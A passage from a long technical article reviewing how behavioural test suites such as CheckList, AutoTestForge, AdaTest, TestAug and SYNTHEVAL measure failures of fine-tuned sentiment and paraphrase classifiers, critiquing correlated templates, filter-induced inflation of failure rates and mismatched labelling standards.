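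Ribeiro and colleagues respond to such doubts by saying that the tests cover skills the task plainly needs. They intend minimum functionality tests to be easy cases, unlike challenge sets built from extreme ones, and they offer CheckList as a complement to benchmarks rather than a replacement. The reply is less convincing for the sentence about Tuesday, but it is convincing for the before/after test. A question site that merged "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" with the same question about eating after 10pm would send readers to the wrong page.

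### Why a thousand cases are not a thousand observations

Because cases from one template tend to pass or fail together, their number exaggerates the precision of the failure rate. Suppose a test has *m* cases and the model's successes on any two of them have an average correlation of *ρ*. The test is then about as informative as

> *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With 500 cases and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about 10. A failure rate of 74% would have a standard error of 14 percentage points instead of 2.

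Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, ran several CheckList tests on their own BERT-base, which was 92.5% accurate on SST-2, compared with 92.7% for Ribeiro and colleagues' model. The two models had similar failure rates on two of the sentiment tests, with 20.7% against 18.8% for change over time, and 38.4% against 38.8% for sentences that contrast the author's opinion with other people's. But on negated positive statements with neutral words in the middle, the new model failed 55.2% of cases and the old one 74.0%. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, but the 74.0% is still only a rough estimate of how often BERT models in general fail this test.

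Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured the effect directly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model ten times, changing only the random seed, and looked at how much its accuracy varied. Write *C*ᵢ for whether the model gets item *i* right (1 or 0). The variance of accuracy over *N* items splits into two parts:

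> Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs *i* < *j*

The first part is how much each prediction varies on its own, and the second is how much predictions change together. On MNLI, an ordinary inference benchmark, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and the first part alone would give 0.18. On HANS, a challenge set built from templates, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but the first part alone would give only 0.10. On a set of numerical problems, it was 3.76 points, and the first part alone would give 0.33. Zhou and colleagues also plotted which HANS predictions changed together during training, and the correlated items formed blocks that matched the templates.

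These figures describe what happens when someone retrains the model, not how well a template represents a skill. A tester with one fixed model can calculate a clustered standard error, which treats related cases as a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that clustered standard errors can be over three times as large as the usual standard errors. Miller's groups were sets of related questions, such as several about the same passage, and cases from one template are related in much the same way.

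If the template is the unit, its wording matters a good deal. RoBERTa failed 34.4% of cases in one before/after test and none in the other, though both depend on the same pair of words. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reworded templates used to test for social bias, keeping the ideas similar. In the sentiment tests, nearly a third of the rewordings changed the result's category. Fifty templates of 10 cases each would therefore give a better estimate of how a model handles negation than one template of 500 cases.

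Separate tests can overlap as well. RoBERTa failed 98.6% to 100% of the cases in four QQP tests about who did what to whom:

| Pair of questions | Correct answer | RoBERTa's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Duplicate | 100.0% |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Duplicate | 98.6% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Not duplicate | 100.0% |
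| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | Not duplicate | 100.0% |

One crude rule would explain the first three rows: two questions are duplicates if and only if the names come in the same order. That rule should also give the right answer in the fourth row. But Luz de Araujo and Roth found, and corrected, an apparent mistake in the released suite, which labels the pairs in that test as duplicates. If Ribeiro and colleagues scored RoBERTa with the uncorrected labels, the 100% failure rate in the fourth row comes from the labels, and the four rows point to one defect instead of four.

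### Training on the failures

A model may fail a test because its training data contained too few relevant examples, or because the model cannot learn the skill from a reasonable number of them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed distinguishing these causes by training the model a little more on some of the test cases, then measuring it on the rest and on the original benchmark. If it does well on both, the training data had a gap. If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model. If the benchmark score drops, the test and the benchmark probably reward different behaviour, perhaps because one has a quirk that the other lacks.

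The models tested were natural language inference models older than BERT. One challenge set added the irrelevant words "and false is not true" to sentences, which misled the models because they had learned to associate negation words with contradiction. Training one model on a hundred of these examples closed over 90% of its performance gap, with no real loss on the benchmark. Training on examples with spelling errors barely improved performance on the spelling-error sets, even for a version of the model that processed individual letters.

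Malon and colleagues did much the same with BERT and CheckList, using only ten examples per test. When neutral words separated a negation from the positive phrase it negated, the failure rate fell from 55.2% to zero, while SST-2 accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.7%. On five QQP tests, BERT's failure rate fell from at least 99% to between 0% and 27%, while its score on the QQP benchmark fell by less than half a point. Updating the model took well under a minute.

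They also shuffled the ten negation examples into SST-2's training data and fine-tuned BERT again from the start. The new model passed every remaining negation case and kept its accuracy of 92.5%. Ten items among 67,349 made the difference, which points strongly to a gap in the data. Such a gap also explains the low held-out error rate, because developers split the training and test items from one collection, so a construction that is scarce in the training set will be scarce in the test set too. Whatever the cause, the original BERT still gets those sentences wrong for users.

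The repaired model may not have learned to handle negation, because every case in that test has the same expected answer, *negative*. BERT could pass by learning that an opening like "I wouldn't say, given" signals a negative sentence, without using the adjective that follows. This shortcut doesn't work on tests that mix positive and negative answers, and the same ten-example treatment did much less there. Failures on the test of change over time fell only from 20.7% to 14.0%, and failures on the test of the author's opinion rose from 38.4% to 39.8%. A more careful method, which also retrained BERT on ordinary items that the first repair had broken, reduced failures on the opinion test to 22.3%, but SST-2 accuracy dropped to 88.5%. Three tests are too few to settle the question. Malon and colleagues call for test suites without templates because template cases are so easy to learn.

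Liu and colleagues had seen something similar with arithmetic. A hundred examples were enough for one model to close the whole gap on a set of numerical problems, but the model may not have learned arithmetic, because three simple rules could get over 80% of the set right. For instance, 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

### How far the repair carries

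The obvious check is to train on some tests and measure on others. Luz de Araujo and Roth did this for the whole of both suites. They first fine-tuned BERT on the benchmark, then trained it further on a mixture of benchmark items and test cases, each time leaving out some of the tests. Working back from their combined scores gives these approximate failure rates:

| What the extra training included | Sentiment suite | QQP suite |
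|---|---|---|
| No test cases | 39% | 37% |
| Other cases from the same test | 3% | 3% |
| Other tests, including some of the same capability | 11% | 30% |
| Only tests of other capabilities | 28% | 35% |

Training on a test nearly eliminates its failures and changes benchmark accuracy by at most a point. The improvement carries over fairly well to related sentiment tests and partly to unrelated ones, but on QQP most of it is lost on new tests. One reason is that some QQP tests look almost identical but need opposite answers. A model that learns from "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" that swapping the names doesn't change the meaning will wrongly label "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" as duplicates.

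Luz de Araujo and Roth also found that a model can pass tests without any skill at the task. After the usual fine-tuning on SST-2, they trained one sentiment model only on invariance and directional tests. A model that always gives the same answer never violates an invariance test. This model came close to giving a single answer within each set, labelling 95% of SST-2's test items negative and all but 0.3% of the minimum functionality cases positive. They advise against training on such tests for now.

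Their earlier study of hate speech detection, *Checking HateCheck* (2022), had similar results. Training on some tests helped BERT with held-out tests of the same capability but not with held-out capabilities, and it lowered scores on ordinary tweets. In the test suite, every text with spaces between the letters was hateful. After the extra training, the model's estimated probability that a tweet begging for a scholarship in spaced-out letters was harmless fell from 98% to 1%.

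Even within one skill, training examples have to vary in the right ways. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, trained BERT to recognise that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same thing, and to compare quantities. It struggled to apply the first skill to sentences of a different complexity and the second to a different range of numbers. They concluded that a successful inoculation may show only that a model has learned the quirks of one dataset.

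*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) examines why BERT trained on MNLI tends to predict that "The lawyer saw the actor" implies "The actor saw the lawyer". BERT might lack the grammar needed to tell these sentences apart, or it might have that grammar from pretraining but never have learned to use it for this task. In the second case, training on a few examples of one construction should help with others too.

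Researchers swapped the subject and object in ordinary MNLI sentences and added the results to the training data. With 1,215 such examples, accuracy on word-order cases in which the correct answer is "does not follow" rose from 28% to 73%, and the MNLI score stayed the same. Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the added examples. It rose from 41% to 89% on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". Here the model seems to have already learned the relevant grammar, but the original training data did little to make it use that grammar.

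Passive sentences were the exception, with accuracy reaching only 13%. Adding passive examples instead of swapped ones resulted in even lower accuracy, at 1%. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT did not learn passives well in pretraining. In Malon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ten examples cut failures on a QQP passive test from 99% to 18%, but the examples came from the same templates as the cases BERT then passed.

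## Datasets and a generated test suite compared on the same models

The studies so far each compared one benchmark with one test suite, but Xing and colleagues ran the same models on several of each. They measured the error rates of four models fine-tuned on SST-2 and four fine-tuned on QQP on 1,820 items from each of three datasets. They then ran the models on human-written templates filled in with the CheckList software, on tests from TestAug (an earlier tool that uses GPT-3 to write cases), and on suites from their own program, AutoTestForge.

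| Sentiment model | SST-2 | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | CheckList | TestAug | AutoTestForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 8.02% | 11.87% | 10.41% | 28.72% | 23.21% | 33.09% |
| ALBERT | 8.68% | 11.92% | 10.98% | 17.02% | 21.44% | 29.83% |
| BERT* | 6.70% | 8.63% | 10.13% | 13.29% | 15.47% | 34.81% |
| RoBERTa* | 4.56% | 5.05% | 9.57% | 4.83% | 10.90% | 25.81% |
| **Average** | **6.99%** | **9.37%** | **10.27%** | **15.97%** | **17.75%** | **30.89%** |

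| Paraphrase model | QQP | MRPC | STS-B | CheckList | TestAug | AutoTestForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 9.53% | 36.86% | 25.33% | 32.58% | 24.69% | 37.97% |
| BERT | 9.38% | 37.68% | 24.29% | 25.86% | 25.70% | 37.57% |
| RoBERTa* | 8.44% | 26.91% | 25.00% | 8.75% | 7.97% | 30.53% |
| XLNet* | 9.14% | 39.90% | 25.05% | 4.14% | 5.23% | 32.27% |
| **Average** | **9.12%** | **35.34%** | **24.92%** | **17.83%** | **15.90%** | **34.58%** |

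DistilBERT and ALBERT are lighter variants of BERT, and XLNet is about BERT's size but is pretrained differently. The asterisks mark models that were also used in selecting AutoTestForge's test cases, which matters a great deal.

The average failure rate is 30.89% on AutoTestForge's sentiment suites, compared with 8.88% across the three sentiment datasets and 6.99% on SST-2 alone. Xing and colleagues treat a higher rate as a sign of a better test. But removing cases that models get right also raises the failure rate, and AutoTestForge does this twice.

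The differences in the CheckList column are smaller and vary by model. BERT fails about twice as often on the templates as on SST-2, and DistilBERT more than three times as often. RoBERTa's failure rates on the templates and the benchmark are nearly equal in both tasks, and XLNet does better on the templates than on QQP. So three of the eight models show no real gap between the benchmark and these templates.

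BERT's 13.29% is also far below the 39% implied by Luz de Araujo and Roth's results for a BERT trained on the same data. Luz de Araujo and Roth ran the whole released sentiment suite, whereas Xing and colleagues used 36 templates, with six sentence structures for each label and three templates for each structure. Their only labels were positive and negative, which excludes the neutral sentences that a two-label model almost always fails. A model's CheckList failure rate therefore depends on which tests are chosen.

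### How AutoTestForge makes a test case

First, a large language model writes descriptions of sentence structures and then templates to match. Xing and colleagues used GPT-4, Llama3-70B and Claude 3 Opus. They prompted each model to write sentences that a sentiment model may misread, and to return only templates that it scored at least 9.5 out of 10 for naturalness. They also made versions in which people wrote the structures, or both the structures and the templates.

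The CheckList software fills each template to make 500 sentences. AutoTestForge picks a fifth of these at random, blanks out some of their words, and fills the blanks with alternatives from a large version of RoBERTa.

Five fine-tuned models then classify every sentence, and the program compares their answers with the label the template implies. If all five agree with the label, the program drops the sentence as too easy. If three or four agree, it keeps the sentence. If two or fewer agree, the label may be wrong, so GPT-3.5 rewrites the case.

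In the next step, which the researchers call expansion, the program replaces words with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, inserts attributes such as nationality, religion or sexual orientation after the subject, and adds spelling mistakes. It then runs three adversarial attacks on the results. An adversarial attack tries small edits, such as swapping two letters or substituting a word, until a model changes its answer.

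Expansion can change what a sentence means. Xing and colleagues give the example of "delicious food" becoming "acceptable food". They try to limit such changes by scoring each replacement word with RoBERTa and rejecting those whose scores differ too much from the original's.

Finally, the program runs the five models again and drops every case where all five predictions match the label. This time it doesn't rewrite the cases where most predictions differ from the label. So if an edit has made the label wrong, the case can stay in the suite and count as a failure for every model that classifies it correctly.

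When software edits text by rule, the expected answer can be wrong. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar set of edits for testing prompted language models. Under its negation rule, the answer should reverse, but the paper's example changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about finding penguins in Miami. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model that correctly kept its answer would fail the test.

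### What the votes do to the failure rate

Suppose one of the five voting models gets 800 of 10,000 generated cases wrong, a failure rate of 8%. The filter then removes the 7,500 cases that all five models get right, leaving 2,500. All 800 errors remain, so the model's failure rate rises to 800 / 2,500 = 32% even though its answers are the same.

Filtering out the easy cases will usually also remove some that a model outside the panel got wrong. If 200 of its 800 errors were among the 7,500 cases removed, its failure rate would rise to 600 / 2,500 = 24%. The filter therefore raises every model's failure rate, but tends to raise it most for models on the panel.

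The filter also means that the five voters' failure rates must average at least 20%, however good they are, because it keeps only cases that at least one of them fails. If five models each failed one case in a thousand, and never the same one, each would fail exactly 20% of the cases that remained.

Four of the eight models compared are the same fine-tuned copies that serve as voters: BERT and RoBERTa for sentiment, and RoBERTa and XLNet for paraphrase. We can look for an effect of this overlap in the suites that start from human-written templates, because Xing and colleagues report results on those templates before and after AutoTestForge processed them.

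| Average failure rate | Human templates before processing | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| Four models that vote | 7.8% | 33.3% |
| Four models that don't | 26.0% | 35.7% |

The voters' failure rate more than quadrupled, while the other models' rose by about 40%. XLNet's rose from 4.14% to 39.01%. The filter should produce this pattern, but it may not be the only cause. The voters started with much lower rates, so they had more room to rise, and the adversarial attacks may have been hard for all the models. The voters may also have had an advantage at the start, because Xing and colleagues used the panel to screen the human-written cases for inconsistent labels.

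Multiplying a voting model's failure rate by the share of cases the final filter kept would undo the filter's effect on that rate. RoBERTa's 25.81% on sentiment would become about 13% if the filter kept half the cases, and about 4.6%, the same as on SST-2, if it kept 18%. Xing and colleagues report neither the share nor the size of the suites. The calculation also wouldn't correct for the first vote, which removes easy sentences before the program makes variants of them.

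Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled study of this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models on natural language inference and multiple-choice questions. They chose one model as the filter, trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the text, and removed the test items these classifiers usually got right. Then they scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

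Most of the models had been 80% to 90% accurate on the inference benchmark MNLI. When the strongest model served as the filter, none scored above 45% on the remaining items, where guessing gets a third right. The models' ranking also depended on the filter. Nearly every model dropped several places when the filter shared its pretraining, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the two separately. AutoTestForge evaluates the same copies that vote, so its bias against them could well be stronger.

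Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more items whose labels human annotators had disagreed on. They could not tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. The same doubt applies to any case that a vote keeps because the models disagree with its label.

### What else raises the headline

Adversarial attacks contribute a lot to the failure rate. Xing and colleagues break down DistilBERT's failure rate by stage, and in most of their suites it exceeds 50% on cases from adversarial attacks. It is relatively low on cases with filled-in blanks, demographic attributes or ordinary typing errors. A suite with fewer attacks would therefore have a lower failure rate for the same model.

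The published failure rates are also maxima. For each way of using a language model to write templates, the researchers built suites with three different models, and each cell of their main table gives the highest of the three failure rates. For example, RoBERTa failed 13.45% of the fully automatic sentiment suite from Claude 3 Opus, 20.59% of the one from Llama3-70B and 23.87% of the one from GPT-4, so the table shows 23.87%. Averaging over the three models would lower AutoTestForge's overall failure rate from 30.89% to about 28.0% for sentiment, and from 34.58% to about 31.8% for paraphrase. These averages are still far above the held-out error rates, so reporting the maximum explains only a small part of the gap.

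Xing and colleagues also conclude that language models write better templates than people do, partly because unexpanded AI-written sentiment templates had a failure rate of 29.03%, compared with 15.97% for human ones. But the 29.03% is a copying mistake, since its row has the same figures for all four models as one of the expanded suites in the main table. Their more detailed results give 15.27%, 11.64% and 27.95% for the three generators. The average is 18.3%, only slightly above the rate for human templates, and two of the three generators had lower rates than the human templates.

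Some averages in the separate table on large language models are also wrong, because they leave out Llama3-8B. With it included, the average failure rate on the paraphrase suite from human templates is 34.47% instead of 26.88%. Neither error changes the main results for the eight fine-tuned models.

The expanded sentences are also less well written. Xing and colleagues used an automatic classifier to rate the sentiment cases from Claude 3 Opus as high, medium or low quality.

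| Source of sentences | Rated low before expansion | Rated low after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.88% | – |
| CheckList | 18.95% | – |
| Human structures, AI templates | 2.25% | 47.34% |
| AI structures and templates | 0.71% | 31.91% |

The classifier is a poor fit for this job. According to NVIDIA's *NemoCurator Quality Classifier DeBERTa*, it takes one or more paragraphs of a web document as input, and the people who labelled its training data considered factors such as depth of information and overall usefulness. A single sentence about a film is unlikely to contain much depth of information. The classifier also correctly identifies only 18% of the texts that people rated high, compared with 73% of those they rated low.

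The comparison before and after expansion is more trustworthy than any single figure because it uses the same classifier on sentences built from the same templates. The jump from 2% to 47% is too large to dismiss. Xing and colleagues attribute the worse results to the deliberate errors and edits, which they regard as part of testing robustness. That's reasonable, since users also make typing errors. But it means AutoTestForge's failure rate of 30.89% combines errors on negation or word order with errors caused by damaged text, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

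### QQP models on MRPC

The four paraphrase models have a slightly higher average error rate on MRPC (35.34%) than on AutoTestForge's suites (34.58%), even though MRPC is an ordinary benchmark from 2005 that wasn't designed to make these models fail. A higher failure rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a test is better.

Three of the four models (ALBERT, BERT and XLNet) even do worse on MRPC than a program that always answers "paraphrase", which would get about 33% wrong. The more likely explanation is that "paraphrase" means different things in MRPC and QQP, not that the models can't recognize paraphrases.

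Dolan and Brockett told their judges to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing "at a high level". They illustrate the standard with four news sentences about scientists sequencing the genome of the organism behind sudden oak death. One credits researchers in the US, another names the Joint Genome Institute, and a third adds that the disease has killed tens of thousands of California oaks. Any two of the four would count as paraphrases. They had considered a stricter rule, but it would have left mostly pairs that were almost identical word for word.

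On a question site, an extra detail often calls for a different answer. The targeted tests for QQP models follow this rule, which is stricter than the one MRPC's judges used. For example, Xing and colleagues say a model should treat "Is Mary a teacher?" and "Is Mary an accredited teacher?" as different because of one added word. A model that has learned this from QQP will reject many pairs that MRPC's judges accepted. If this explanation is right, most of the errors on MRPC should be paraphrases that the models rejected, but Xing and colleagues give only the totals.

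An experiment by Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, shows how much the standard alone can matter. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model about the same MRPC pairs in three ways, changing only the description of what they were looking for:

| Question put to the model | Error on MRPC | Error on simple true paraphrases | Error on non-paraphrases from SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
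| Are the sentences "paraphrases"? | 23.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Are they "expressing the same content"? | 37.5% | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| Are they "semantically equivalent"? | 45.9% | 34.7% | 1.0% |

The model's MRPC error rate nearly doubled even though its parameters stayed the same, apparently because the last two wordings made it stricter. The other two columns show that, with those wordings, it missed more true paraphrases and wrongly accepted fewer other pairs. Dolan and Brockett used the phrase "semantically equivalent" with their own judges, who evidently applied it more loosely than Llama 3 did.

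The error rates on STS-B have a similar problem. STS-B pairs have a similarity score from 0 to 5 instead of a yes-or-no label, and Xing and colleagues counted every pair scoring 2.5 or more as similar. Michail and colleagues had a semantics expert and a student relabel 338 STS pairs that scored between 4 and 5, and only 109 of them (32%) were labelled paraphrases. Many pairs just above 2.5 must therefore be non-paraphrases, and a QQP model is marked wrong when it correctly rejects one. All four models have error rates between 24% and 25.4%, which would make sense if many of their errors come from the cut-off.

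Labelling standards don't explain everything, though. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, also trained models on QQP and tested them elsewhere, on MRPC and on pairs of tweets. Their scores combine accuracy with F1 and average over the two outside datasets:

| Model (base size) | Score on QQP | Score on MRPC and tweets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 89.8 | 70.9 |
| ALBERT | 88.7 | 68.0 |
| BERT | 89.4 | 67.5 |
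| XLNet | 89.4 | 65.8 |

This order matches the one in Xing and colleagues' MRPC column, which comes from a separate set of training runs. Yang and colleagues also had people label the outside pairs after seeing instructions and a few examples from QQP. They were still adjusting the human score, which they give as 78.5 in one place and 85.4 in another. Both scores are well below 100, which suggests that the outside labels are hard to predict from QQP's examples. People still beat BERT by at least 11 points, so differences in labelling conventions don't fully explain BERT's difficulty.

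The meaning of sentiment varies less from site to site. The SST-2 models' average error rate is only 2.4 percentage points higher on Yelp's business reviews than on SST-2. Rotten Tomatoes is an exception, even though SST-2 comes from the same excerpts and the models had probably seen many of them in training. RoBERTa's error rate on Rotten Tomatoes is 9.57%, more than double its 4.56% on SST-2. The two datasets differ mainly in their labels, since Rotten Tomatoes still uses the whole-review verdicts that Socher and colleagues replaced.

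### Which model looks best

On QQP, the four paraphrase models are within 1.1 points of each other, and each error rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A buyer who had only that column might reasonably call them equal. The other columns disagree with that verdict and with each other:

| Test source | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | RoBERTa, 8.44% | ALBERT, 9.53% |
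| MRPC | RoBERTa, 26.91% | XLNet, 39.90% |
| STS-B | BERT, 24.29% | ALBERT, 25.33% |
| CheckList | XLNet, 4.14% | ALBERT, 32.58% |
| TestAug | XLNet, 5.23% | BERT, 25.70% |
| AutoTestForge | RoBERTa, 30.53% | ALBERT, 37.97% |

XLNet is the best model on CheckList and the worst on MRPC. ALBERT and XLNet are 0.4 points apart on QQP but 28 points apart on CheckList. This comparison is better evidence that a benchmark can hide defects than AutoTestForge's headline finding, because both models are tested on the same cases and the difference doesn't depend on the templates resembling real questions. The 28-point figure is rough, though, because there are few templates and XLNet was one of the models used to screen their labels.

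None of these columns gives a general ranking. Someone who wants to merge duplicate questions, where a "not" or a change of word order matters, has reason to prefer XLNet to ALBERT. Someone who wants to group news reports of the same event would probably do better with RoBERTa, which scores 13 points higher than XLNet on MRPC. The QQP score would not have helped with that choice, because across the models that Yang and colleagues trained, it was only extremely weakly related to performance on the outside pairs.

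The sentiment models are easier to rank, since RoBERTa has the lowest error rate in every column. BERT comes second on all three datasets and on both CheckList and TestAug, but last on AutoTestForge. Two of the five sentiment voters are versions of BERT, so its drop in rank resembles what Phang and colleagues found when they filtered with models related to the one being evaluated. However, two of the other voters are versions of RoBERTa, which still comes first.

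## Tests that language models write in search of failures

AutoTestForge writes its test cases first, then discards the easy ones. Other tools base new test cases on the failures they have already found. This helps them find defects that a fixed set of templates misses, but their failure rates also depend on how well the search works.

### A search with a person in the loop

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, a tool in which a language model proposes tests and a person judges them. The user chooses a topic, such as negated positive statements, and supplies a few tests. AdaTest puts about seven of them in a prompt for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which continues the list. AdaTest collects 25 to 150 suggestions, runs them through the model under test and sorts them by how badly it does. The user reads only the top few, keeps the valid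 ones and groups them into subtopics. The next prompt includes these new tests, with the worst failures near the end, where they influence GPT-3's output most.

Repeating this produces tests that come closer to making the model fail. One person testing Microsoft's commercial sentiment service began with "This is not good", which the service gave a 0% probability of being positive. The service gave a suggested sentence about pizza a probability of 28%, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a probability of 94%.

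Ten people with a background in machine learning tried AdaTest and CheckList on this service and on GPT-2, an older text generator. They had eight minutes per task and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. They found many failures on topics where the 2020 CheckList study had reported failure rates of 4% and 0% for the same service. For example, the service labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. A template can miss this kind of failure because it may vary the noun hundreds of times without changing the tense. Unless Microsoft had made the service worse in the meantime, the low failure rates on those templates were misleading, just as a low held-out error rate can be.

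In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a service that detects toxic comments, would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every test themselves. Because they always used AdaTest second, practice may explain some of the difference, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

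Half of the 24 people were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote statements for both sides. Six more people checked whether they could see themselves appropriately posting the statements written for their own side. They approved statements about twice as often when the writer shared their politics. So even when a person approves each test, its validity depends on whether that person knows how the users in question write.

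Both results are counts of failures per minute, not rates over users' texts.

### Generated tests without a search

Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) also used GPT-3 to write tests in *TestAug*, but did not choose cases by whether the tested models failed them. Each prompt contains a description of a CheckList test and three example cases. When a word from one of the examples reappears in GPT-3's output, the program turns it back into a slot, so "No one appreciates that air traffic controller" becomes a template that also works with other verbs. They got 1,441 new sentiment templates from 29 old ones. The new sentences were also more varied. In samples of 1,100 sentences, a parser found 480 distinct grammatical paths in TestAug's sentences and 84 in CheckList's.

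GPT-3 often produced cases that didn't fit the description. Two of the researchers checked a sample for each test, and the share of valid cases ranged from 47%, for a test on active and passive questions, to 100%. For tests where the share was below 90%, they trained a classifier to remove invalid cases. Twelve of the fifteen classifiers for sentiment and paraphrase were at least 90% accurate, and the worst was 87%, so some wrong labels probably remain.

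They then built a shared test set from CheckList and TestAug cases. The last two columns below show failure rates after further fine-tuning on the remaining cases from one suite or the other.

| Model | Held-out error | Failure rate on shared tests | After training on CheckList | After training on TestAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment (SST-2)** | | | | |
| ALBERT | 7.3% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 11.3% |
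| BERT | 7.6% | 33.9% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| DistilBERT | 10.0% | 29.5% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| RoBERTa | 5.7% | 14.2% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| **Paraphrase (QQP)** | | | | |
| ALBERT | 9.3% | 38.1% | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| BERT | 9.1% | 36.0% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| DistilBERT | 10.3% | 49.8% | 12.5% | 1.1% |

The failure rates are 2.5 to 5 times the held-out error rates. No one selected the cases because these models failed them, and neutral is not the expected answer in any of the eleven sentiment tests, so neither of these factors exaggerates the rates. The failure rate still depends heavily on the choice of tests. Xing and colleagues measured a rate of 15.47% for a BERT sentiment model on their own selection of TestAug cases, less than half the rate here.

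Yang, Haque and colleagues included the last two columns because they consider the raw failure rates of two suites incomparable, since the suite with the higher rate may contain fewer failures. They instead compare how much each suite's cases help to repair a model. TestAug's cases clearly help more on paraphrase. On sentiment, the differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs, which for BERT had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The result also depends on how much of the shared test set came from each suite, since models learn most from cases like those in the test.

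Tests can also be generated from benchmark items. In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this with a program that strips a sentence from SST or QQP down to its basic structure, then puts the removed parts back one at a time, sometimes with altered wording. Their example begins with "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire", then adds back the date and finally a clause about how the fire started. The expected answers come from rules about how the resulting sentences relate to each other.

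The program reported 5,301 failures on sentiment and 261,879 on question pairs. Ji and colleagues put its precision, the share of reported failures that are real, at 97.5% for sentiment and 92.7% for question pairs. The sentiment failures were only about 2–3% of the tests, less than the usual held-out error rate on SST-2, while the question-pair failures were a little over half.

The rule for question pairs helps explain that high rate. It treats any two sentences from one chain as different in meaning, because one contains information that the other lacks. But Quora might reasonably keep a single page for "How can I learn Spanish?" and "How can I learn Spanish quickly?", and a model trained on Quora's labels could have learned to label such pairs as duplicates.

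### Twelve patterns from 100,000 sentences

In *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), people write the templates after a language model has helped them find possible failures. The researchers had Meta's LLaMA 2 7B write 100,000 sentences, each from a prompt of five words taken from a film review. They ran the sentences through two fine-tuned sentiment models and through LLaMA itself. For each sentiment model, they kept the 10,000 sentences on which its probabilities differed most from LLaMA's. Annotators looked for recurring phrases in these sentences and turned what they found into templates with known answers.

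LLaMA was used only to pick out sentences worth reading. It classified 93.0% of SST-2's validation sentences correctly, and the stronger of the two sentiment models, a RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets, classified 92.4% correctly. Because their accuracies are so close, a disagreement between them is very weak evidence of which model is wrong. The method also misses sentences that both models get wrong in the same way.

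The paper highlights RoBERTa's accuracy, which was 92.4% on SST-2 but 10.17% on sentences such as "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." This table shows the failure rate on that template and some of the other templates. The second model is a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2.

| Test | Correct label | RoBERTa-large | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2 validation data** | | **7.6%** | **9.0%** |
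| "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." | Positive | 89.8% | 97.2% |
| "I thought this book was nice. I was wrong." | Negative | 42.7% | 55.2% |
| "I don't think this book is awful." | Positive | 29.5% | 53.1% |
| "I can't find anything awful to say about this book." | Positive | 8.5% | 94.1% |
| "There can't be any better book than this one." | Positive | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| "This book is not nice." | Negative | 0.6% | 0.0% |

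Each figure is a rate over all the sentences from one template, with no filtering by result, but annotators had already chosen which patterns to write up. The twelve patterns have 22 versions, and RoBERTa does better on 13 of them than on SST-2. Its average failure rate over the 22 is 23%, and more than four fifths of that comes from four versions about a changed opinion and one with the phrase "a perfect little atrocity". The result still establishes that RoBERTa mishandles a changed opinion, a defect that its SST-2 score does not reveal. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues suggest that critics turn from praise to blame more often than the reverse, which would explain why the model does worse when "awful" comes first.

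DistilBERT and RoBERTa are 1.4 points apart on SST-2, but DistilBERT's average failure rate over the 22 versions is 57%, 34 points higher than RoBERTa's. The annotators drew on disagreements from both models, so the choice of patterns doesn't obviously favour either one.

### How the search sets the failure rate

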